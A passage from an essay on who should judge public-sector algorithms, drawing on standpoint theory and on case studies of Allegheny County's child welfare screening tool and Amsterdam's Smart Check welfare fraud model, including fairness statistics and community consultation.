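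In *Algorithmic injustice*, Birhane (2021) applies similar ideas to data science, in an approach she calls relational ethics. She contrasts it with a "rational" outlook, in which a detached observer looks for knowledge that holds everywhere. On the relational view, people become who they are through their relationships and come to know things by being involved with those things. Her sources include Collins, the African philosophy of ubuntu, and a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as active engagement with the world.

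Her practical advice is to start with the people an algorithm harms most, rather than with what benefits the majority. A reviewer would ask what a tool is for and whom it harms before trying to even out its errors, since a tool without bias can still be used to punish or spy on people. She also wants data scientists to put understanding ahead of prediction. If the benefits office found more mistakes in the claims of people who move often, it would first ask why they move. Its decision would stay open to revision, because ideas of fairness change.

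Birhane goes further than Harding and writes that the groups most harmed hold "the epistemic authority to recognize injustice and harm". They have lived through it, she argues, while the mostly privileged people who build the systems are badly placed to see it. That supports giving their reports a lot of weight, but "authority" suggests that their reports settle the question. Some of her own examples count against this. Researchers found by measurement that pedestrian-detection systems make more errors with darker-skinned people, which a pedestrian couldn't easily have noticed. Birhane acknowledges that such harms may be invisible to both designers and communities.

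In her conclusion, she also describes rethinking ethics as undoing past and present injustices to minoritised people. Repairing those injustices is a separate reason to start with these groups, and it would hold even where they had no special insight.

### Who gets into the room

In practice, people often apply standpoint theory by deferring to whichever member of a marginalised group is present. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects to this in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). A journalist named Helen had offered to give him a story because he is Black and she did not know what being Black was like. She was imagining a kind of poor neighbourhood where he had never lived. His parents had entered the United States under rules that favoured skilled workers, which helped him get into advanced classes at school and then into university. These advantages set him apart from the people in Helen's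 story, and they were also the reason he was on the phone with her.

Anyone who reaches a newsroom or an advisory panel has passed through filters like these. Deferring to them tends to produce what Táíwò calls elite capture, in which a group's most advantaged members control its agenda and resources. The benefits office could cause this unintentionally. If its panel meets at two on a Tuesday and works from a forty-page briefing, it will attract claimants who have free afternoons and are used to reading reports, while someone who lost her home after an investigation probably won't come.

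Táíwò accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory and admits that deferring to members of marginalised groups is often better than earlier practice. Wylie and Harding could agree with most of what he says, since neither thinks that belonging to a group is enough to make someone an expert on it. He wants people to build new institutions rather than manage the conversation in existing ones.

His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water supply in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. The state's environmental agency, which had fifty trained scientists, said the water was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents teamed up with scientists who had laboratories, gave their neighbours sampling kits and proved the report wrong. The state later agreed to a $600 million settlement. The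 emergency manager who had overseen the switch was Black, like many of the residents, but this did not protect them.

Flint strongly supports the argument from knowledge, but it concerned a question that laboratory tests could settle, and no such test can settle whether a benefits office should score its claimants. For that kind of decision, choosing panel members by lot, paying them and covering their childcare is a better guard against elite capture. An unrepresentative panel may still notice most of the harms, but it has no claim to decide for other people.

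### Disagreement and low expectations

Choosing members more widely will also bring in more disagreement. One claimant may want to scrap the score. Another, whom a caseworker once singled out for his accent, may think he would be treated better under a score. A third may want more checks, because every newspaper story about fraud makes her neighbours suspicious of her.

Standpoint theorists have dealt with differences within a group in different ways. Hartsock reluctantly set aside differences of race and class to look for what women had in common, because she saw that this could make lesbians and women of colour invisible. Harding expects people who start from different women's lives to contradict one another, and thinks everyone can learn from the results. Her approach works well for questions of fact. The claimants who disagree about the score may both be right, one about the score and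 the other about the caseworkers, in which case the office has learned of two problems. But the office still has to choose what to do, and if the claimants vote, the many with settled addresses can outvote the few who keep moving.

People may also fail to object to things that are bad for them. Philosophers and economists call preferences adaptive when people who have long gone without something adjust their wishes to what they expect to get. Amartya Sen's best-known example comes from a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. A claimant who tells the panel that three weeks without money is just how things are may have adapted too.

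Reviewers could abuse this idea by treating anyone who disagrees with them as a victim of low expectations. Milanovich (2025), in *Distinguishing Situated Knowledge and Standpoint Theory*, says that a critical standpoint involves interpreting marginalised people's beliefs in light of the ideology that distorts them, rather than just accepting them. If the reviewer does the interpreting, she may repeat the mistake Fals-Borda admitted to in Colombia. It would be safer to tell claimants what other offices do, such as continuing payments during a check, let them talk it over, and then ask again. Opinions they still hold at that point deserve more trust.

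People who get used to bad treatment tend to ask for less, so a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an institution treats people well. When someone who is used to bad treatment does complain, the complaint deserves to be taken seriously, though she can still be wrong about the cause.

### From "people object" to "it is wrong"

Suppose the claimant says that her payments stopped for three weeks, that the score was the reason, and that this was unjust. She is about the best witness to the missing payments. The office's records can show whether the score was the reason. Whether it was unjust is a moral question, and her experience is relevant to it but does not settle it. She knows how bad those weeks were and may convey this even if she gets the dates wrong, a possibility that the philosopher Kelly Oliver's distinction between testimony and witnessing allows for. An official weighing that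 harm against the public's interest in correct payments needs to hear how bad it was. But he might understand everything she says and still think the check was justified.

A large public protest leaves the same gap. In 2020 the pandemic stopped England's A-level exams, on which university places depend, and the regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to moderate teachers' assessments. The algorithm lowered 39 per cent of the grades. *Precision justice* describes the dispute that followed. Ofqual's research found that poorer students and those at state schools were more likely to be marked down. The UK's statistics regulator later reported that attainment gaps had not widened, and attributed much of the public's anger to a perception that poorer students had lost out. Both findings can be true if teachers had been more generous to those students.

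So if the protesters meant that the gaps had widened, they were probably wrong. But a student could also object that the algorithm had marked her down because of how earlier pupils at her school had done. Comparing average grades doesn't answer that complaint, which is about being judged on other people's results. Anyone who checked only whether the gaps had widened would have missed this better objection.

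It would be unreasonable to make people state the principle behind their objection before anyone listens, since Carmita Wood couldn't have done so. An objection is a reason to look for what is wrong, and a stronger reason if people in different circumstances raise it independently. *Not all biases are bad*, a paper on machine learning in radiology, adds that dismissing people's concerns about an algorithm can itself be unjust. On that view, the office would owe the claimant a proper hearing even if her objection turned out to be mistaken.

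The gap matters less for legitimacy, because a panel with binding authority could reject the score without proving it unjust, just as voters can turn down a stadium they don't want. But a majority vote wouldn't make it right to cut off a few people's income without a hearing.

People still need principles when their testimonies conflict and more facts won't help. *Public Justification and Normatively Meaningful Bias* imagines a bank whose algorithm grants fewer loans to members of an ethnic minority. The difference disappears among applicants with the same income, assets, education and credit history, but members of the minority do worse on these measures because of discrimination in schools, housing and work. A rejected applicant calls the algorithm biased, and a loan officer replies that it predicts repayment accurately. They could agree on every fact and still need a principle about whether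 a lender must make up for injustices that others committed. The paper argues against imposing an egalitarian answer on people, so the question of who may decide comes up again. Defenders of principlism would call this specifying and balancing principles, and the applicant could take part in it.

In medicine, repairing past injustice can conflict with the interests of other patients. *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare* considers diagnostic algorithms that may harm groups who are under-represented in the training data, such as dark-skinned patients with melanoma, a skin cancer. A dark-skinned patient could say that releasing the algorithm for everyone else continues a long history of neglect, while a light-skinned patient could say that she may die waiting. The paper supports releasing it for light-skinned patients in some circumstances, provided that care for the others stays the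 same. It argues that past injustice doesn't justify withholding a benefit from some people when this helps nobody else, and that the injustice should be addressed by other means. An advocate of repair might reply that withholding the algorithm could help dark-skinned patients, because hospitals may lose interest in collecting better data once most of their patients have an algorithm that works. Dark-skinned patients would have good reason to raise that worry, and a hospital's record on earlier promises would help show whether they were right.

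## Child welfare screening in Allegheny County: expert review and workshops with families

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a score much like the benefits office's since August 2016. When somebody reports a family to the county's child welfare hotline, a computer scores the family, and staff use the score to help decide whether to investigate. The stakes are higher than at the benefits office because an investigation can end with a court removing a child from home. Before the launch, the county's Department of Human Services commissioned an ethical analysis from two academics and held meetings about the tool. Researchers have separately asked parents and social workers what they think of such scores.

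### From a phone call to a score

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes how Allegheny County decides which child welfare reports to investigate. State law requires the county to investigate any allegation of abuse. The county can choose whether to investigate the other reports, which mostly allege neglect and made up about three-quarters of the 15,768 reports in 2017. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation. The county built the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to inform only this decision, and it doesn't show the tool's score to investigators or courts.

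Screeners could already search the county's records on everyone named in a report, but they had little guidance on how to weigh what they found. The tool searches the records and weighs the results. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) lists some of its 21 data sources, including child welfare records, jail bookings, and publicly funded treatment for mental illness and addiction. A family that pays for treatment privately would presumably not appear in the treatment records.

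The first version combined more than 100 facts about each child in a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability. It then gave each child two scores from 1 to 20. One showed the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other showed the risk that somebody would report the child again if the county didn't. The screener saw the highest score of any child in the household, even if the report was about a different child.

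The second version, introduced in November 2018, predicts only removal from home. If the highest score is above 17 and there is a child under 16, the screener sees "High Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides this in writing. For some low-risk families with older children, the default is not to investigate. The tool is still in use. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes it in the present tense on its current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, and Rittenhouse and her co-authors, writing in 2026, treat a third version from July 2019 as the latest.

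The web page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the tool predicts whether a court will remove the child from home. The two can differ, because a court may leave a child in a dangerous home or remove one from a safe home. The county defends using removal as a stand-in for harm because a judge decides it and every party has a lawyer. It also checked the scores against hospital records. Of the children with the highest score, 0.65 per cent went to hospital for self-inflicted injuries or suicide attempts, compared with 0.03 per cent of those with the lowest, so the score reflects some real danger.

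The county gives the first version's accuracy as 70 per cent, having earlier published a higher figure by mistake. This is the approximate chance that a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed had a higher score than a randomly chosen child whom it didn't, rather than the share of predictions that were right. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the second version scored 76.

Staff often depart from the score. The county published these figures for neglect reports in the two years to November 2018.

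| Score category | Reports investigated | Investigations after which the county opened a case |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31% | 35% |
| Medium | 42% | 37% |
| High | 47% | 41% |
| "Mandatory" | 61% | 45% |
| No score | 23% | 29% |

Investigators couldn't see the scores, but they opened cases more often for families with higher scores. This suggests the score carries some information about which families need help, though the differences are modest and investigators could see much of the same family history.

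Hornby Zeller Associates, the consultants who evaluated the launch, surveyed 18 screeners in early 2017 (*Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation*, 2018). Half were confident that the tool could assess risk accurately. One doubter said it took no account of a family's circumstances, such as services that were already helping. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, a study of child welfare generally, Wildeman (2026) found similar complaints in transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers did not resist the tool on principle, but they paid attention only to very high and very low scores and seldom changed their decisions to match.

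### The case from accuracy

The ethics reviewers were Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at Berkeley. Their *Ethical Analysis* (2017) is based on two papers by the tool's developers and mentions no conversations with families. The county calls the analysis independent, although Dare and several of the developers had co-written a 2012 paper on predicting risks to children.

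The reviewers' main argument compared the tool's mistakes with those screeners already make when deciding which families to investigate. They held that predictive models are more accurate than checklists or even very good professionals, and that the models' error rates are easier to see. Fewer errors would mean fewer families wrongly stigmatised and fewer children left in danger. They concluded that it was "hard to conceive of an ethical argument" against using the most accurate instrument, and that failing to use it would itself raise ethical problems.

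The expert reviewers addressed consent partly by pointing to when the scoring took place. The county had decided to score families after a report rather than score every child at birth, so it already had a reason to look at their records. Screeners were also entitled to search the same records by hand.

Race was a harder issue because Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have some contact with the child welfare system, and a model that learns from past decisions may repeat any bias in them. Dare and Gambrill compared this with policing, where a biased record of stops and searches leads to more stops and searches. They thought child welfare was different because a high score leads to a home visit, which can correct the score, and then to help for the family. They approved the tool on conditions that included training, continued monitoring, adequate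 funding, effective services, and supportive rather than punitive responses to high scores.

The contrast with policing depends heavily on that last condition. Under the first version, about 9 per cent of investigations into neglect reports led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days. Some of those children surely needed protection, but a parent could reasonably deny that an investigation that might end in a child's removal is simply an offer of help. The reviewers acknowledged that contact with child protection can be a burden, and weighed it against the interests of children who might go without help.

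The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the county's screening tool for *The Devil is in the Details*, which treats design choices as policy decisions. The audit found that the tool could label households with disabled members as higher risk, and that the county could have built it in other ways that might discriminate less without meaningfully changing its accuracy. If several designs are about equally accurate, accuracy can't decide between them, and somebody has to choose on other grounds. The ACLU asked the county and the developers to comment on its analysis and says it got no reply.

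Dare and Gambrill also did not ask whether a family's poverty should count as a reason for suspicion. They mentioned poverty twice, once as a possible innocent explanation for racial disparities and once to point out that staff already drew negative conclusions from it. Both remarks compare the tool with existing practice, so they don't address a parent's objection to that practice itself.

### What the county did with the advice

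In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the reviewers' conclusions and quoted their line about the most accurate measure. It said consent and privacy were not "relevant concerns" because the county already owned the data and the same staff already had access to it. The reviewers had made similar points but still asked for rules on using information about relatives and housemates who weren't the main subject of a call.

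The county adopted more of the practical advice. It gave screeners three hours of training on the score's meaning and limits, restricted access to trained staff, and hired two outside evaluators. It also agreed that better prediction had to lead to better services, but said its immediate concern was choosing the right children to investigate. It added that the "intervention" that followed a prediction was the investigation itself, whereas Dare and Gambrill's argument had assumed it would be help for the family.

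When the county launched the tool, it reduced the number of families staff had to visit before deciding whether to investigate, which is hard to reconcile with the review. Staff previously had to visit families with a child under seven, and the reviewers noted that these visits seemed to reduce racial disparities. The county lowered the age to four, though staff could still visit other families whenever they saw a need. It listed this change among the steps it had taken with ethics in mind. Evaluators at Stanford University later found a slight rise in repeat reports about children aged four to six whom the county had not investigated.

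### Two sets of workshops

The two main workshop studies cover child welfare generally rather than Allegheny's tool. Brown and four co-authors published the earlier one in 2019. *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, by the New Zealand design research group Toi Āria, outlines the study. The group ran the workshops in the United States in 2018 with three universities. The 83 participants included families involved in the child welfare system, agency employees and service providers. Two of Brown's co-authors, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, had helped build the Allegheny tool.

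*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier workshops by Brown's team, which worked with a child welfare agency that was developing a predictive model. The team asked participants about scenarios built around particular design choices. Participants were uncomfortable with algorithmic decisions, largely because they distrusted the system that would use them. The team recommended greater transparency and better communication.

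Stapleton's team worked independently of any agency and asked whether such models should exist at all. They held seven workshops over Zoom with 35 people, mostly social workers and parents whom an agency had investigated; several were both. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California. Two workshops were only for affected parents, so that they could talk without officials present, and leaders of a parents' organisation helped to run them.

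Each workshop began with 10 minutes on how predictive models work. Participants then spent an hour discussing what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, the pros and cons of predictive models, and what workers and interventions would be like in that system. In the last 20 minutes, each person wrote down at least four ideas for changing either the models or child welfare, and the group gathered ideas into a shared list without having to agree on them.

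Most participants opposed the current models, which they thought made existing problems worse. They suggested using data instead to evaluate agencies and caseworkers, to advise teachers and others with a legal duty to report suspicions when not to report, and to direct resources to families before anything went wrong. They also suggested safeguards in case agencies kept the models, and changes that needed little or no technology.

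Both teams found people who distrusted child welfare agencies. In a workshop about designing a score, participants express that distrust as discomfort with the score, which can seem fixable by explaining the score better. But a parent who thinks the agency removes too many children may trust it even less once she understands how it chooses which families to investigate. Stapleton's questions let such a parent criticize the agency itself. They also let participants propose scoring the agency, which would have been an odd answer to a question about which data a family's score should include.

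The question probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Stapleton's team recruited 13 people through the parents' organisation, which trains advocates and may attract parents with strong views, and the team says that it argues against current models. But Alexandra Chouldechova co-wrote both papers, so the two teams weren't entirely separate. Stapleton's participants filled in almost the same survey before and after their workshop, and their views hardly changed, which suggests that they arrived with their objections rather than learning them from the facilitators.

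Neither study gives much guidance on what abused children would want. Stapleton's team excluded anyone under 18 and recruited few adults who had been adopted or in foster care. The team acknowledges that they might see things differently from parents and workers. A child may have more to fear from the county's failure to investigate than from the needless investigations that parents have good reason to fear.

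### Who counted as the community

The county says it consulted widely. It held six meetings about the tool. The first three were with "key external stakeholders and funders", and the other three were open meetings to which it invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the ACLU. It also reported to existing advisory bodies. Scott Hollander, who ran a local organisation representing children in the system, told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) that he had been to several meetings and thought people took the comments seriously.

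Pandey and Saxena examined eight of the county's documents, from the 2014 call for proposals to a 2024 evaluation, to see who speaks in them and what the county recorded. They conclude that "community" mostly means professionals, such as service providers, advocates, foundation staff and a family court judge. Families appear only as people the county holds data on, never as participants. Pandey and Saxena say that affected families in Brown's workshops objected that the tool treats poverty as a sign of danger to children, but the documents never record this objection. They call this an example of the "legibility trap", an agency's habit of recording only the input that fits its categories.

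Their reading is mostly right but slightly oversimplified. Hornby Zeller Associates list "consumer groups" among those at the county's meetings, which may have included people who used its services. They also record a worry that the tool might preserve or worsen "racial or socioeconomic disparities". So somebody did raise class, but as a question about unequal results rather than the purpose of the score. The presenters replied that the tool should ideally make decisions more consistent and leave less room for screeners' biases. When the evaluators interviewed outsiders after the launch, they spoke to providers, advocates, foundations and the judge, but no parents. The judge said she couldn't assess the algorithm herself but trusted the people who had presented it.

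The evaluators' interviews also cast some doubt on how much these meetings influenced the project. The county says that feedback from them shaped it throughout, but gives no example in its 2019 answers. One outside participant said that the presentation hadn't changed in two years. Screeners asked for the second version to take account of the current allegation. The county was initially against this, but agreed because it made the screeners more confident in the score. Staff can ignore a tool they don't trust, which gives them leverage that the families it scores don't have.

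The poverty objection did reach the county by another route. In January 2018 Virginia Eubanks published *Automating Inequality*, which argues that American policy has often treated poverty as a crime and that computers make this treatment harder to escape. Allegheny was one of her three main cases. The county said her account contained numerous inaccuracies and published a rebuttal, which is listed on an older page from its Department of Human Services. Pandey and Saxena didn't include the rebuttal in their eight documents.

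In its 2019 answers the county also said that receiving public benefits such as food assistance had lowered the score for 45 per cent of families, compared with similar families who didn't receive them. That is fair evidence that benefits don't always count against a family, but the scores of the other 55 per cent didn't fall. The figure also doesn't explain why receiving benefits should affect the score at all. The second version left out benefits data, which critics might have welcomed, but the county's reason was that its current data no longer matched the records the developers had used to build the model.

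### What happened to the racial gap

The evidence on the tool's results is more favourable to the county than its record of consultation. According to the county's summary, the Stanford evaluators found that the tool didn't increase the overall investigation rate, but led staff to investigate more children who turned out to need further help. The gap between Black and white children in how often the county opened a case also narrowed.

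Rittenhouse and colleagues have since measured the racial gap in investigations using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county investigated reports involving Black children about 11 percentage points more often than those involving white children. The researchers calculated

(*B* after − *B* before) − (*W* after − *W* before),

where *B* and *W* are the shares of reports about Black and white children that the county investigated. The answer was −3.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −4.7 to −1.9. The gap in removals within three months also fell, by about 1.7 points, or nearly half. Both effects were concentrated among the highest scores, where the county investigates by default.

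Two of these three authors helped to build the tool, but readers can check their method. It assumes that nothing else changed the gap at the same time. They write that, as far as they know, the launch didn't coincide with other changes to screening, yet the county's response to the ethicists describes the new policy on home visits. That policy probably doesn't explain the improvement. If compulsory visits had been reducing disparities, cutting them back should have widened the gap.

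*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions workers made using the tool with those the algorithm would have made alone. According to Pandey and Saxena, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children, which workers reduced to 9 per cent by considering the whole family and allowing for the tool's limits. Rittenhouse and her co-authors object that the comparison is theoretical, since the county never meant the tool to work without people.

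That objection is correct, but the comparison is still useful, and the findings are compatible. Cheng's team compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse's team compared them with workers who had no tool. Workers and the tool together may produce less disparity than either would alone. Cheng's result would matter a good deal if the county gave staff less freedom to disagree with the tool. Eubanks (2018) had asked the county to publish any plans to do so, along with the tool's error rates. In 2019 the county said it was considering a "stronger approach" to bring decisions on very high and very low scores closer to the model. Rittenhouse's result gives some support to firmer defaults for high scores, but Cheng's is a reason to keep letting staff override them.

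None of these measurements can settle the objections that parents raised in Stapleton's workshops. Rittenhouse and her co-authors judge errors partly by whether a removal followed, so an unwarranted removal can't show up as a mistake. A racial gap can also close because an agency investigates more white families. The Stanford evaluators attributed the smaller gap in opened cases partly to the county opening cases for more white children. The county was right to act if those children were in danger, but a parent who thinks that agencies already intrude on too many poor families would want to know how many of the children were.

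## Welfare fraud screening in Amsterdam: the advice of a council of benefit recipients

When Amsterdam built an algorithm to screen welfare applications, people on welfare had a formal place in the decision to use it, unlike the families whom Allegheny County scored. A standing council of recipients and their advocates saw the plan more than a year before the city tried it on live applications, and advised the city in writing to stop. The city piloted the algorithm anyway, then dropped the project.

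The main account is Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The statistics come mostly from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Amsterdam gave the journalists its code and several versions of the model, but data protection law prevented it from sharing applicants' records. Lighthouse therefore wrote tests for the city to run, and the city sent back only the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

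### What the city built

When somebody applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application and passes anything suspicious to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon the applicant to city hall or visit her home unannounced. Her payments may be late during the investigation. Harry Bodaar, a former fraud investigator who advises the city on welfare policy, said that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

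The city began designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first sorting. It wanted to conduct fewer investigations, find a real problem in a larger share of them, and reduce bias. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought it could keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection, since people who are overpaid have to return the money. The city also wanted to avoid repeating a recent disaster. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of defrauding the childcare benefits system, partly because of an algorithm's risk profiles. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

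Smart Check used 15 variables, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The claimant at the invented benefits office could have explained the number of addresses. Neither the city nor the journalists say whether anyone on the council brought up this variable.

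The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which calculates a separate contribution for each variable and adds them together, so staff could see how much each variable raised or lowered an applicant's score. The model flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, the official entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, one employee then checked whether the application really needed investigating, another investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

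The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The city consulted the Civic AI Lab at the University of Amsterdam, whose scientific director, Sennay Ghebreab, warned that using this data could carry old biases forward. The sample was also unrepresentative, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in their ordinary work. The city admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

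The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project. Staff also assessed its effects on privacy and human rights.

### The council's answer

The Participation Council (*Participatieraad*) had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients, advocates and representatives of interest groups. They received a monthly allowance and advised the city on work and welfare, whether or not it had asked. The city could ignore their advice, so Arnstein would probably have put the council at placation, the fifth rung of her ladder.

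City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021 and met with the council twice more. The site openresearch.amsterdam, where the city publishes its research, describes an in-depth presentation of the algorithm's purpose, data, variables, bias analysis and effect on the work of staff, followed by questions. The members then deliberated and issued formal advice. Anke van der Vliet, who had helped found the group Women on Welfare in the 1970s, told the journalists that members wanted to know whether the algorithm would help or hurt them, and that "everyone was against it."

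In March 2022 the council advised the city to end the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Members thought it was discriminatory to treat variables such as year of birth as signs of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small percentage of irregularities. They also objected to the city using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. Officials could resolve the complaint about age by deleting a variable, but the complaints about proportion and control were objections to having the project at all.

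Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. He thought there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system, and that members feared another scandal. Van der Vliet partly confirms this, saying that they distrusted the plan from the start. But the council gave reasons that anyone could check, and officials had little ground to call the fear irrational, because they had just seen a government fall over a similar algorithm. If de Koning was right, the city was asking people how to improve a system they didn't want at all.

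### What 3 per cent implies

The council's letter put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent. Some invented detection rates show why that matters. Out of 1,000 applications, 30 would be fraudulent and 970 honest. Suppose a model flags 80 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 10 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 24 fraudulent applications and 97 honest ones, so four out of five people it flags have done nothing wrong. If *f* is the share of applications that are fraudulent, *d* the share of those that the model flags, and *e* the share of honest applications that it flags, the proportion of flags that are correct is

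*d* × *f* / (*d* × *f* + *e* × (1 − *f*)).

If 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent and the system flagged 80 per cent of those, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about 2.5 per cent of the other applications for at least half of its flags to be correct.

A defender of Smart Check could reply that caseworkers face the same 3 per cent rate of fraud. If they flagged 18 of the fraudulent applications and 120 of the honest ones, the model would catch six more frauds and spare 23 honest people an investigation. When fraud is rare, anyone who screens for it will raise many false alarms, so the low rate can't show that a model is worse than a person. The city was also looking for innocent mistakes that could leave people in debt, which the fraud rate doesn't include.

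The 3 per cent figure does justify a demand for evidence. With 30 frauds to find in 1,000 applications, even a perfect model could catch only 12 more than these caseworkers do. Most of the possible benefit is in reducing false alarms, and the city would get it only if the model were better than its staff at sorting honest applications, which nobody had shown in March 2022. Otherwise the city would be scoring 970 honest people for very little benefit.

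### Which false alarms the city counted

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. One measure of this is the renter's measure from the earlier example, the chance that someone who has done nothing wrong gets flagged:

P(flagged | nothing to investigate) = *FP* / (*FP* + *TN*).

*FP* stands for false positives, the people whom the model wrongly flags, and *TN* for true negatives, the people whom it rightly leaves alone. A city that used this measure would compare the result for, say, Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, Amsterdam chose a slightly different one. It divided the false positives by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating:

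P(flagged and nothing to investigate) = *FP* / all applicants in the group.

For the first version of the model, Lighthouse calculated both, along with two other common measures.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants (the city's measure) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
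| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30 per cent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who had done nothing wrong, non-Dutch applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The figures differ because investigators had judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications to be worth investigating, against 47 per cent of the Dutch ones, which left fewer non-Dutch applicants for the model to flag wrongly. If the city had achieved equality by its own measure, by lowering the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged to 13.7 per cent, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 per cent chance of being flagged, against 26 per cent for a Dutch one. If the investigators had been harsher on non-Dutch applicants, the city's measure would have understated the harm.

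The city rejected the measure in the last row because it thought this measure focused too much on the model's efficiency and too little on the effect on vulnerable groups. That is a fair argument for counting false alarms, but it supports counting them among innocent people at least as much as it supports the city's choice. Welfare recipients could also have discussed this choice without any statistics. The city reports that staff showed the council a bias analysis, but not that they asked its members which kind of unfairness they minded most.

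### A bias that changed direction

The city tried the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as those with Western ones, even though none of its variables recorded nationality. The team also checked caseworkers' decisions, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model, and found that the caseworkers erred in the opposite direction.

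To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. It gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among past cases that had been worth investigating, and did the reverse among cases that hadn't. This weakened the link the model had learned between a non-Western background and making mistakes. On the earlier applications, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

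The city then piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to the city, the pilot lasted from April to August 2023; Lighthouse Reports says it lasted from June to August.

| | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| First model | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
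| Reweighted model, earlier applications | Roughly equal | Men still at a disadvantage |
| Reweighted model, pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

Nobody has fully explained the reversal, but part of it could be chance. In a hypothetical pilot of 800 men and 800 women, if the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men, a 22 per cent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged about 98 of the women. A fair process would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. The city had promised to rule out discrimination, but this result could neither rule it out nor confirm it.

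That may be why the accounts of the pilot differ so much. openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists found that the model flagged more people than the old method, though it was supposed to flag fewer, and was no better at identifying applications that needed investigating. Lighthouse Reports thought the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low, a predictable result because more than half of the training cases were worth investigating. Raising the threshold would have reduced false positives, but it would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

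It is also unclear what the model was compared with. According to the Pulitzer Center article, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' analysis, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city would have had to compare it with decisions from another period. The journalists published their data and code, and their account fits better with what the officials did next. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. He later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot showing that the algorithm "contained enormous bias".

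### De Zwart's objection

By then the project had another critic, Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. He had been advising the city informally on its AI systems for nearly two years when he saw the plan for Smart Check in February 2023. He agreed that the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend, but he thought the project was "fundamentally a bad idea".

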